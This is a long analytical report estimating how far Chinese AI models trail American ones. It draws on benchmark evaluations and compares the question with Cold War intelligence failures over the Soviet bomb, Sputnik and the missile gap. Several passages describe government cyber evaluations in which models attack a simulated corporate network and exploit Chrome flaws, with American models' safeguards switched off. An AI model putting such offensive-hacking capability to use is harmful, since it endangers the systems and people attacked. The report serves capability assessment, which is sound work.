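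Percentage gaps in test scores also shrink when the tests become too easy. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, CAISI measured 96% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 90% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model scored only about 6% lower, but it got two and a half times as many questions wrong. A shrinking percentage gap may therefore mean China is catching up, or that both countries' models are approaching full marks.

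### The dispute over DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the evaluation, on nine benchmarks and published the results on May 1, 2026. It called V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had tested, but estimated that it was about eight months behind the American frontier, level with OpenAI's GPT-5. DeepSeek's own tests put V4 Pro level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old.

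| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 32% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private set) | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in existing software | 81% | 74% |
| FrontierScience | Expert-level science | 79% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Difficult science questions | 96% | 90% |
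| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 100% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | 96% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 99% | 96% |

On CAISI's overall scale, GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek scored 800. The 460-point difference means GPT-5.5 had about 14 times DeepSeek's odds of solving a given task. Nearly all of the visible gap comes from the first three benchmarks, two of which, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, use tasks that are not public.

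Developers can tune a model to a public test, or accidentally train it on test questions that have spread across the internet. Unpublished tasks prevent both, but outsiders can't check them. CAISI built PortBench itself and had not described it in detail when it published the results.

CAISI also has an interest in the outcome. It belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, responded to an earlier evaluation by declaring that "American AI dominates," according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says CAISI probably has a political agenda, and notes that CAISI's chart shows a widening gap while the index of Artificial Analysis, a private testing company, showed a roughly constant one.

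Several facts count in CAISI's favor. It chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it was running the model properly. DeepSeek also did badly on ARC-AGI-2, which belongs to an independent foundation. CAISI reported a result that favored DeepSeek as well. The model cost less to run on five of seven benchmarks than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability.

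The same pattern had appeared earlier on public tests. In late 2025 CAISI found that the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking scored 89.3% on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, close to GPT-5's 89.8%. On Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, Kimi scored 40% and GPT-5 scored 73.5%. Both benchmarks are public, so secrecy alone cannot explain why Chinese models do worse in CAISI's evaluations, and the kind of task also matters.

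CAISI's estimate also depends on its weighting. It gives five subjects equal weight, so the single hacking benchmark counts as much as all three mathematics benchmarks together. Giving mathematics more weight would have produced a shorter lag. Eight months is a reasonable estimate of the lag on hard and unfamiliar work, but it is too long for standard problems.

### Chinese models and hacking

In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measured cyber ability alone and found shorter lags. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares open-weight models with closed ones. In practice this meant comparing Chinese models with American ones, because the two leading open-weight models it tested were DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

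The institute first gave each model 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and allowed five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which had come out five months before DeepSeek's model.

The models then attacked "The Last Ones," a simulated company network of about 20 computers. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek was more than seven months behind on this test, because it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier of hacking ability even when it was new.

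UK AISI concluded from these results that the best open-weight models trailed by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. The models they matched dated from February 2026 or earlier. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability the institute had seen, and it did not predict whether open-weight models would match them as quickly.

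### Three answers for Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and its results restarted the argument about whether China had caught up. Moonshot published scores on 35 benchmarks. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's best public model, on 12. However, scaling01 points out that 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic work (long tasks that a model carries out with software tools). None of the 35 tested hacking, and none was a serious test of mathematics.

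K3 looked strongest on the Artificial Analysis index, where it ranked third in the world. From the index's past scores, scaling01 calculated that K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the American frontier, while the two countries' trend lines were 2.9 months apart. Artificial Analysis chooses the weights of its tests by hand, and agentic work and short programming problems then made up 58% of the total. For this reason scaling01 treats the index as a measure of everyday usefulness rather than general ability.

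Epoch had not yet published a score for K3, so scaling01 estimated one with Epoch's method, using early results from Epoch and Moonshot. The estimate was 155.5, with a 90% range of 153.9 to 158.2. That put K3 between two OpenAI models, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. The trend lines gave a lag of 6.1 months. Mathematics was one weakness. On FrontierMath, a very hard benchmark, K3 trailed the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro.

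Hacking tests showed the widest gap. UK AISI and CAISI (2026) tested K3 on ExploitBench, a benchmark of 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. A model earns credit for each stage of an attack, and the last stage is gaining the ability to run any code on the victim's machine. K3 never reached that stage, while the best American models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. K3 scored 32% overall, compared with an American average of 76.2% reported by The Decoder.

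K3 also attacked "The Last Ones," reaching step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models. But it completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, and GLM-5.2 had reached only step 11 on average, so Chinese models had improved quickly. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards, so they measured what the models can do, not what ordinary customers can get them to do. They called their results preliminary, and K3's overall hacking score is based only on ExploitBench.

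The results are consistent with Moonshot having tuned K3 for popular tests. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suspected this because K3 seemed brittle outside them (*Import AI 465*). Anthropic competes with Moonshot, but scaling01 suspects something similar and suggests a second cause. American companies block dangerous hacking requests, so a Chinese developer that trained its model on American models' answers would learn little about hacking from them.

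Both explanations may be partly right, but the tests would still give different results because they measure different abilities. A company choosing a programming assistant could reasonably treat K3 as almost level with the American frontier, but a government worried about cyberattacks could not.

### Models that outsiders cannot test

Nearly all of these estimates leave out models that have not been released to the public. The most important case in 2026 was Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced it on April 7 but restricted access to selected organizations because of its hacking ability. Anthropic employees had been using a version since February 24, but the public could not use a comparable Anthropic model until the company released Fable 5 in June. CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation, published in May, compared only publicly released models, so it excluded Mythos Preview.

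A hidden model affects the two lags differently. The backward-looking lag depends on when an American model first reached K3's level, so Mythos Preview, which was far better than K3, had no effect on it. A hidden model lengthens that lag only if it reached the follower's level before any public model did.

OpenAI's o3 may be an example, since OpenAI announced it on December 20, 2024, almost four months before releasing it. If the announced version was already as good as the released one, Kimi K2 Thinking was more than ten months behind in November 2025 rather than about seven. Chinese developers also have unreleased models, which would shorten the gap. But scaling01 thinks American companies spend longer on safety testing and that this could add about a month to China's true lag.

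The forward-looking lag changes more, because the follower has further to go to match a better hidden model. Anthropic had scored Mythos Preview only on its own version of Epoch's index. scaling01 converted that score to Epoch's scale and got about 161, with a 90% range of 158 to 166. Based on the trend in Chinese models, scaling01 expected China to reach 161 in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic's announcement, or in late December 2026 at the earliest. In April, the forecasting group Sentinel had asked its forecasters when an open model would match Mythos Preview. Their average answer was December 15, 2026, but their range ran from May 2026 to May 2028.

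By one measure, China got there earlier. In *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong discussion, a commenter reported that Epoch had given Kimi K3.1 Pro a score of 162. Moonshot began selling the model on October 23, six and a half months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and before scaling01's range for Moonshot alone, which starts on November 7.

The comparison is rough because the score for Mythos Preview is a conversion and Epoch's scores can change as new results come in. A model that matches Mythos Preview on a general index also may not match it at hacking, which is why Mythos Preview was restricted. Still, the trend lines seem to have made Moonshot look slower than it was.

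### Estimates from the end of 2026

Estimates published between October and December 2026 disagree as much as earlier ones. Zhang Yaqin, who founded Tsinghua University's institute for AI industry research, told China Daily in October that China was two to three months behind. Before DeepSeek's breakthrough, he said, the gap was two to three years. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* also gives two to three months, down from 12–14 months. A report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, puts the gap at 3 to 12 months, which includes most of the other estimates. Huxiu published a Chinese translation of the report in September, titled *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026).

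The estimates for Kimi K3.1 Pro differed much as they had for K3. It was about three months behind on Raschka's combined index but six months behind on Epoch's. According to the LessWrong commenter, GPT-5.5 Pro had first exceeded Kimi K3.1 Pro's score on Epoch's index on April 23.

*Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives the longest recent figure, reporting on November 27 that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind. Ahmed says the pressures on Chinese developers include export controls and an American crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. The figure describes how large the gap might become, so it does not contradict a lower estimate of the gap in November.

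The Artificial Analysis index, on which K3 had looked so close in July, showed a much wider gap by December. On December 8 American models held all top ten places. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, ranked twelfth with 47 points, 18 behind Claude Fable 5.2. The gap had been four points in January, according to Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026).

American releases caused part of the wider gap. In little more than a month the best American score rose by seven points and the best Chinese score by one. But Artificial Analysis had also changed its test, and unpublished questions now make up 60% of the score, so the four-point gap in January and the 18-point gap in December are not directly comparable. The revised test nevertheless strengthens CAISI's case. Critics had cited this index against the government's results, but Chinese models did worse on it too once it included more questions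 that developers could not have seen.

China's price advantage had also become less certain. In UK AISI's tests in July, one long attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. But in December, Huxiu reported, an average task on the Artificial Analysis index cost $5.08 with Z.ai's GLM-5.4 and $1.01 with the American GPT-6.2 Sol, which also scored 15 points higher.

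A lag in months also cannot show how the gap would change if American companies slowed down. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides Chinese capability into what China produces itself and what it gets from the United States, for example through smuggled chips and distillation. If American models improved more slowly, Chinese developers would have less to learn from them, so the present lag is a poor guide to how quickly China would catch up.

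*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that America's main advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China, and that a research lead of a few months matters less. Even if the two countries had equally good models that needed the same computing power, the United States could run about nine times as many copies, including copies that do AI research.

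## What is a technological surprise, and when has a rival surprised America before?

Kimi K3.1 Pro arrived sooner than expected from the trend in Chinese models. This was a small *technological surprise*, a rival's technical advance that arrives earlier, cheaper or in a different form than one had estimated. Much larger surprises changed American policy during the Cold War. The US government has since declassified many of its estimates from that period, so historians can compare them with what the Soviet Union was doing.

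### Kinds of surprise

The National Academies' *Preventing Technology Surprise* (2026), a report on US Army research, defines surprise as "a mismatch between what is expected and what is experienced." By this definition, an event can surprise a president without surprising the scientists who follow the field. A rival can also surprise others by doing less than expected.

Estimates can be wrong about timing, cost, method or use. For timing, the Army report cites British radar, which was more advanced than Germany's in 1940. For use, it cites the German invasion of France that year. Germany did not yet have its famous heavy tanks, but it grouped the tanks it had with motorized infantry and aircraft and broke through weak points in the French line.

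The CIA misjudged how the Soviet Union was making plutonium, a kind of error that can lead analysts to watch the wrong factories. A reactor that makes plutonium needs large amounts of either heavy water or pure graphite. According to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*, the CIA knew in 1951 that the Soviet Union could make plenty of heavy water, but not that the Soviets had chosen graphite.

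The Army report's categories do not include cost, which matters a great deal in AI because a cheaper method lets a developer with few chips do work that seemed to need many. Analysts who misjudge the cost of an advance can therefore misjudge when a rival will make it.

In *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026) call a surprise "strategic" only if it overturns basic planning assumptions, catches decision makers unprepared and requires a major response. They acknowledge that the label therefore depends partly on how a government chooses to react.

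### Why warnings fail

*Non-State-Led Strategic Surprise and U.S. Foreign Policy* calls Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 book on Pearl Harbor the seminal analysis. Wohlstetter explains surprise as a problem of telling signals from noise. American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages before the attack, and some of those messages pointed to Hawaii. But officials also had many reports that pointed elsewhere or meant nothing, and the important signals became easy to pick out only after the attack. By her account, collecting more information can make the problem worse.

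In *Surprise Attack*, Richard Betts puts more blame on political leaders. He studied Pearl Harbor, the Korean War and three Arab-Israeli conflicts, and concluded that intelligence services usually gave warning but leaders did not believe it. Analysts can be just as stubborn. In 1973, Israeli intelligence had ample evidence that Egypt and Syria would attack but interpreted it to fit a preconception, according to *Intelligence and the Unknown Unknown* (Bar, 2025). Bar distinguishes such cases from "fundamental surprises," which nobody had considered possible.

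Michael Handel, who taught at the US Naval War College, wrote about technological surprise. One of his cases, which the National Academies retell, concerns metal strips that confuse radar. Germany tested them during the Second World War but stopped the work because it feared Britain would learn of it and develop a countermeasure. Britain developed the same weapon anyway and used it against German radar. Handel concluded that it is safer for a country to assume its enemy knows as much as it does.

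He had also warned, in *The Yom Kippur War and the Inevitability of Surprise*, against projecting one's own military doctrine onto an enemy. The two pieces of advice are compatible because a rival probably has access to the same science but may use it differently, since it has different resources and aims.

### The Soviet atomic bomb

In October 1946 the CIA's analysts estimated that the Soviet Union would probably be able to produce an atomic bomb between 1950 and 1953. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) shows that their later estimates became more precise and less accurate. By July 1948 they gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable. They repeated those dates on August 24, 1949, and five days later the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in Kazakhstan.

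The United States learned of the test from radioactive dust, which an American weather plane collected on filters while flying from Japan to Alaska on September 3. The dust set off the 112th alert of a new detection system. Natural events had caused the other 111. Burr (2009) notes that some CIA analysts were so cut off from this work that they repeated the 1953 estimate three weeks after the test.

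The size of the CIA's error about when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb depends on which of the agency's dates one counts from. Its director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told Congress, "I don't think we were taken by surprise," and spoke of an error of a few months. That figure holds only if one counts from mid-1950, which his own memo to President Truman had called "remotely possible," as the Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* shows. Counting from mid-1953, the date the memo called most probable, the error was almost four years. Langan Riekhof and Lin put it at five years or more, but the memo they cite also gives mid-1953. Fay (2014), in a history thesis, argues that historians are wrong to treat such estimates as predictions at all. Even so, a president who read "most probable" would reasonably have planned for 1953.

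The analysts erred partly because they used the American program as a timetable. In June 1947 they judged that the Soviet Union had at best a small pilot reactor, like the one the United States had first run in December 1942. The Americans had needed 31 months to get from that reactor to their first bomb test. Adding 31 months to June 1947 gives January 1950, which the analysts called the "absolute lower limit."

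But Soviet scientists did not have to repeat the American program. They knew that a bomb would work, could read what the US government had published about its own, and had help from German specialists and spies. Burr estimates that spying saved them a year or two. As late as 1950, CIA analysts did not believe that spying had helped at all.

The other cause was overconfidence in a bottleneck. The United States had a near-monopoly of rich uranium ore, while some Soviet ore contained only 1 or 2% uranium. The Americans and British bought up foreign supplies, and Western governments restricted exports of equipment. The analysts assumed these measures were working and did not know that by 1946 the Soviet Union was mining usable deposits in the Ural Mountains.

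Analysts had strong evidence that their view of the Soviet atomic program was wrong. In early 1947 an informant reported that a chemical plant at Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The United States made only three to five tons a year. The only plausible use for so much was to refine uranium, and the analysts calculated that it was enough for up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month, far more than the Soviet Union's known ore could supply. But they trusted the ore figures, which came from prewar geological surveys, and concluded that the Soviet program was going badly.

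Wohlstetter's account does not fit this case well, because the calcium reports were clear, detailed and consistent with wartime aerial photographs. Steury mentions that one CIA scientist of the time blamed hubris. Steury himself suggests that the analysts, mostly scientists, were more comfortable with geological data than with reports from informants.

### Sputnik

The Soviet Union was open about its plan to launch a satellite. In July 1955 the White House announced that the United States would put one into orbit during the International Geophysical Year, a scientific program that ran from July 1957 to December 1958, and Soviet officials soon announced the same plan. According to *Sputnik and US Intelligence* (Ryan and Keeley, 2017), the CIA told President Eisenhower in December 1955 that the Soviet Union could launch a simple satellite by 1958, and in March 1957 it revised the date to 1957.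 That summer a Soviet scientist told a colleague that the launch would come in September or October. Sputnik went into orbit on October 4.

Eisenhower had chosen to wait for the Navy's Vanguard rocket, although the US Army had offered to launch a satellite about a year sooner with its existing Redstone. He preferred Vanguard because it would carry better scientific instruments and keep military rockets secret. He also wanted to establish that a satellite could lawfully pass over another country, so that spy satellites could follow. His adviser Nelson Rockefeller had warned in 1955 that the prestige at stake "makes this a race that we cannot afford to lose." Betts's explanation fits this case better, although Eisenhower believed the warning about the satellite and doubted only that coming second would matter.

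Ryan and Keeley conclude that there was no intelligence failure, but they were writing in the CIA's own journal. Vince Houghton, a historian at the International Spy Museum, told Code and Dagger (*CIA to Release New Sputnik Documents*, 2017) that such documents are sometimes meant to protect the agency that produces them. *Starting to Crack a Hard Target* (David, 2020) gives a less flattering account, in which the United States had no equipment that could track launches from the main Soviet test site at Tyuratam. It therefore learned of the first Soviet long-range missile test, and of Sputnik, from Soviet announcements.

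Both accounts can be true, because knowing that a rival will soon be able to do something is different from knowing when it will act. The CIA was right about the year but could not give the day, and a report on September 30 left the impression that no launch was imminent. Herbert Scoville, who had led the CIA's scientific intelligence, later told trainees that "we guessed right, but still did not succeed." Ikani argues in *Beyond the Binary* that warnings should be graded on a scale from full success to complete failure. By that standard, the CIA's warning was a partial success.

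Sputnik shocked the American public, partly because many people had thought the Soviet Union was technically backward. It also raised a more serious fear that a rocket that could put a satellite into orbit might also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. The government responded in 1958 by creating the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), now called DARPA, which funds ambitious military research.

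### The missile gap

After Sputnik, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was building intercontinental missiles much faster than the United States. In February 1959, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed to have organized their mass production, and CIA analysts believed him. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a once-secret CIA history, compares the main estimate of the period, which the intelligence agencies approved in February 1960, with the number of launchers the Soviet Union had.

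| Date | Actual Soviet launchers | Main US estimate | US Air Force estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The main estimate of the Soviet missile force for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high. The analysts had judged Soviet capabilities mostly correctly but misjudged Soviet plans. They knew that the first Soviet missile worked, and because tests continued, they assumed that the Soviet Union would deploy it widely. But the missile was huge and hard to handle, and its fuel could not stay in the rocket for long, so Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a few and wait for a smaller successor.

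In April 1960 a team from several agencies finished reviewing about 95 suspected Soviet missile sites and could confirm only the test range. The Air Force replied that American spy planes had not covered enough of the country. CIA analysts asked American missile builders what a large program would require, and calculated that it would take up to 500,000 construction workers, who would be hard to hide. American experience had been a poor guide to when the Soviet Union would build an atomic bomb, but it was useful for estimating how much work a missile force needed.

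The military services' interests also affected the estimates. The Air Force, which wanted more missiles and bombers, gave the highest figures, and the Army and Navy gave the lowest. Parkinson and Potter write that the many dissenting footnotes in the 1960 estimate served each service's short-term interests. Senators, including John F. Kennedy, used the supposed gap to attack Eisenhower. On May 1, 1960, the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane that was on its way to photograph suspected missile bases, and the flights over Soviet territory ended.

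Better evidence came from the first American spy satellites, which returned usable photographs from August 1960, and from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who told the CIA and the British that the gap was a hoax. In September 1961 the intelligence agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 intercontinental launchers. The declassified text, the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961), also gives a figure of 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within range of targets in Europe. The Soviet Union had built a large missile force, but few of its missiles could reach the United States. The Air Force still disagreed and estimated about 50 intercontinental launchers, partly because Soviet foreign policy was aggressive. That was evidence about Soviet intentions, but only weak evidence of how many missiles existed.

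### What carries over to AI

Cold War history is an imperfect guide to AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several differences recur in these works: AI is software with uses throughout the economy, private companies lead its development, it changes very quickly, and outsiders find it hard to verify what a developer has. Hatz thinks the comparison is still useful, partly because it can show which nuclear policies would fail if applied to AI.

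The uranium error is the closest parallel to the AI race because advanced chips are now the scarce input that the United States tries to keep from its rival. An analyst who assumes that the restrictions work could dismiss good evidence of progress, as the CIA did with the calcium. Drawing on work by Sastry and colleagues on governing compute, Hatz notes two limits to the parallel. Chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive. Also, unlike a bomb, a model can be copied by anyone once its developer publishes the weights.

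The missile gap is also a less reassuring precedent for AI because models can be copied. Almost six years after its first successful long-range test, the Soviet Union had only 91 launchers, so the United States had time to discover its mistake. A company that has trained a powerful model can immediately run copies of it on all the suitable chips it has.

Stalin's security ministry ran the Soviet bomb program and prevented its scientists from publishing, whereas Chinese AI companies publish many of their methods and most of their models, which American researchers can test within days. A surprise in AI may therefore come from public information that officials have not read or understood, as Langan Riekhof and Lin say happened with DeepSeek's R1. Wohlstetter's problem of noise matters more when the signals are scattered among tens of thousands of papers.

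Some advances, however, leave nothing to photograph. Filters on a plane revealed the Soviet bomb, and satellite photographs dispelled fears of a missile gap. Satellites can also show a new data center, but not a training method that gets twice as much from the same chips. Until a company releases or describes such a method, there may be little evidence of it beyond computer files and what its employees know.

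Keeping American methods secret might not preserve a lead either. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose work Hatz reviews, studied how Soviet spies obtained secrets from the Manhattan Project. He concluded that even with security as strict as at Los Alamos, where the United States designed its first atomic bombs, the key ideas in AI would leak and rival teams would stay close behind.

The pace of AI also leaves less time to correct mistakes. The missile gap dispute lasted almost four years, from late 1957 to September 1961. That is about as long as the time between OpenAI's release of ChatGPT and December 2026.

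## Why did DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3 surprise Americans?

DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026 alarmed American investors and officials more than any other Chinese model has. Both companies had already published strong models and many of their methods, so Americans could have foreseen much of what surprised them.

### What Americans expected before DeepSeek

In June 2023, Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding argued in *Foreign Affairs* that Chinese language models were well behind American ones and depended heavily on American research. The New York Times reported in February 2024 that China was at least a year behind in generative AI and might be falling further back. In May 2024, Eric Schmidt put the American lead at two or three years, which he called an eternity. Many Chinese executives agreed that China was behind, including Joe Tsai, the chairman of Alibaba,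 who estimated in April 2024 that the gap was about two years.

The longer estimates were probably too high even then. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American models by at most 14 months on Epoch AI's index. Schmidt changed his mind earlier than most, telling ABC News in mid-December 2024 that China had caught up remarkably over the previous six months and naming DeepSeek as an example.

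DeepSeek belongs to High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund. DeepSeek released its V3 model on December 26, 2024, and reported that V3 performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On January 20, 2025, it released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. It published the weights of both models.

### How DeepSeek built V3 and R1

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which it uses 37 billion for each token. Each expert layer contains 256 small networks, and a router sends each token to the eight that suit it best. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, so training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³), or 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. A model that used all 671 billion parameters for every token would have needed 18 times as many, although it would probably have performed better.

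A router that keeps sending work to the same experts overloads some chips and leaves others idle. Developers usually prevent this by adding a penalty during training, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead slightly adjusted each expert's score, lowering it when the expert was overloaded and raising it when the expert was underused.

The second saving was in memory. A language model relates each new token to the earlier ones, so it stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every token it has processed. With long documents, these lists can fill a chip's memory. V3 compresses each token's key and value into one much shorter list and rebuilds them when needed. According to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), this shrinks the stored data by up to 93.3%, so the same memory can hold nearly 15 times as much text.

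DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the more usual 16-bit ones. Shorter numbers take up less memory and let chips calculate faster, but they cause larger rounding errors, so DeepSeek kept the most sensitive steps at higher precision. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) described V3 as the first proof that 8-bit training worked on an extremely large model.

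R1's main advance was in reinforcement learning. DeepSeek began with an experimental version, R1-Zero, which it trained without any human examples of reasoning. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. A program then checked them by comparing the result of a mathematics problem with the known solution or by running code against a set of tests. Each answer received a score, its *advantage*, based on how it compared with the other 15:

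advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If four of the 16 answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer then gets an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.58. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct answers more likely. Because it compares each answer with the group's average, DeepSeek did not need to train a second large network to judge the answers, as an older method required.

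During training, R1-Zero's score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches without being shown how. But its answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek added thousands of readable examples and further rounds of training.

R1 scored 79.8% on the same competition, against 79.2% for OpenAI's o1, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The two models were also almost level in competitive programming. But R1 scored 71.5% on difficult science questions, where o1 scored 75.7%, and 30.1% on a test of factual knowledge, where o1 scored 47%. DeepSeek had matched o1 at the kinds of work it could check automatically, and was further behind elsewhere.

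### What the $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek's most famous number is the $5.6 million it reported as V3's training cost. It calculated this by multiplying the hours its chips had worked by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip per hour. It later published the cost of turning V3 into R1, calculated the same way.

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
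| V3: training on longer documents | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: all stages | 147,000 | $294,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

The number of chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for training V3 is plausible, although some Americans suspected the company of hiding a much larger training run. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used a standard formula to predict that a model like V3 would need about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the reported 2.8 million. The paper concluded that DeepSeek's training was consistent with the known scaling laws.

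This figure covers only the price of renting chips for the final run, so it was a mistake to treat it as the cost of developing the model. DeepSeek stated that it left out earlier research and the experiments used to choose the model's methods, data and design. It also omits salaries and failed runs. DeepSeek needed 2,048 chips to complete the final run in under two months. If each chip cost $30,000, buying them would have cost about $61 million, 11 times the reported figure. SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had spent about $1.6 billion on servers, though they could use these for many projects.

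The figure looked even more remarkable beside the cost of American models. *LLMs4All* (2025), a survey of language models, compares it with an estimated $50 million to $100 million for OpenAI's GPT-4. But OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 more than two years before V3 came out, and methods had improved since. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a fairer comparison, and Dario Amodei wrote in January 2025 that it had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. By his account, DeepSeek had saved money, but much less than the headlines implied. Amodei runs a competitor and was arguing for export controls at the time.

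### The shock of January 2025

Investors took a month to react to DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost. On January 27, 2025, after DeepSeek's app had reached the top of Apple's American download chart, Nvidia's shares fell 17%. The company lost about $589 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company in American history. Investors feared that if a frontier model cost so little to train, technology companies would not need the chips they had planned to buy.

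President Trump called DeepSeek's release a "wake-up call" for American industry. The investor Marc Andreessen had already called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment." The comparison fits better than he may have intended, because the Soviet Union had also announced its plans before launching Sputnik.

Investors were wrong about the chips. Technology stocks soon recovered as OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies announced investments of many billions of dollars, according to InternetUA's *Китайська модель Kimi K3 від Moonshot AI обвалила акції чипмейкерів США* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Wall Street Journal report. A company with a cheaper way to train models can spend less, but it can also build a better model for the same money or serve more customers.

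In September 2025 NIST, a US government agency, reported that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, security, adoption and even cost, which had been DeepSeek's main attraction. But the tests came eight months after R1, and by then DeepSeek's rivals had released better and cheaper models.

Anyone who read DeepSeek's papers could have predicted much of V3. The company wrote that it had already tested the design's two main parts, the mixture of experts and the compressed memory, in V2, which it released in May 2024. It had described its reinforcement learning algorithm in February 2024, and in November it released a public preview of its reasoning model. ChinaTalk published a translated interview with DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, the same month.

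R1 was harder to predict. Before January 2025, outsiders did not know whether building a reasoning model required large numbers of human examples or some secret technique. DeepSeek showed that a strong base model and automatic checking of its answers were enough to produce most of a reasoning model's ability. A careful American analyst could have expected a good, cheap Chinese model around the end of 2024 but had less reason to expect one that matched o1 in mathematics.

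### What Americans expected before Kimi K3

By the summer of 2026, American officials had stopped talking about a lead of several years. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* reports that AI leaders and policymakers "took comfort" in estimates that the lead was six to 12 months. In May, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind, which fell within that range.

Moonshot put Kimi K3 on sale on July 16, the day before the World AI Conference opened in Shanghai. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the largest open-weight model any company had announced. Moonshot published the weights on July 27. The company acknowledged in its launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), that K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall and that users would notice the difference.

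### How Moonshot built K3

K3 took DeepSeek's approach further. It uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token, or 1.8%, compared with 3.1% in V3. It also stores most of its weights as 4-bit numbers, half as long as the 8-bit numbers DeepSeek used for much of V3's training.

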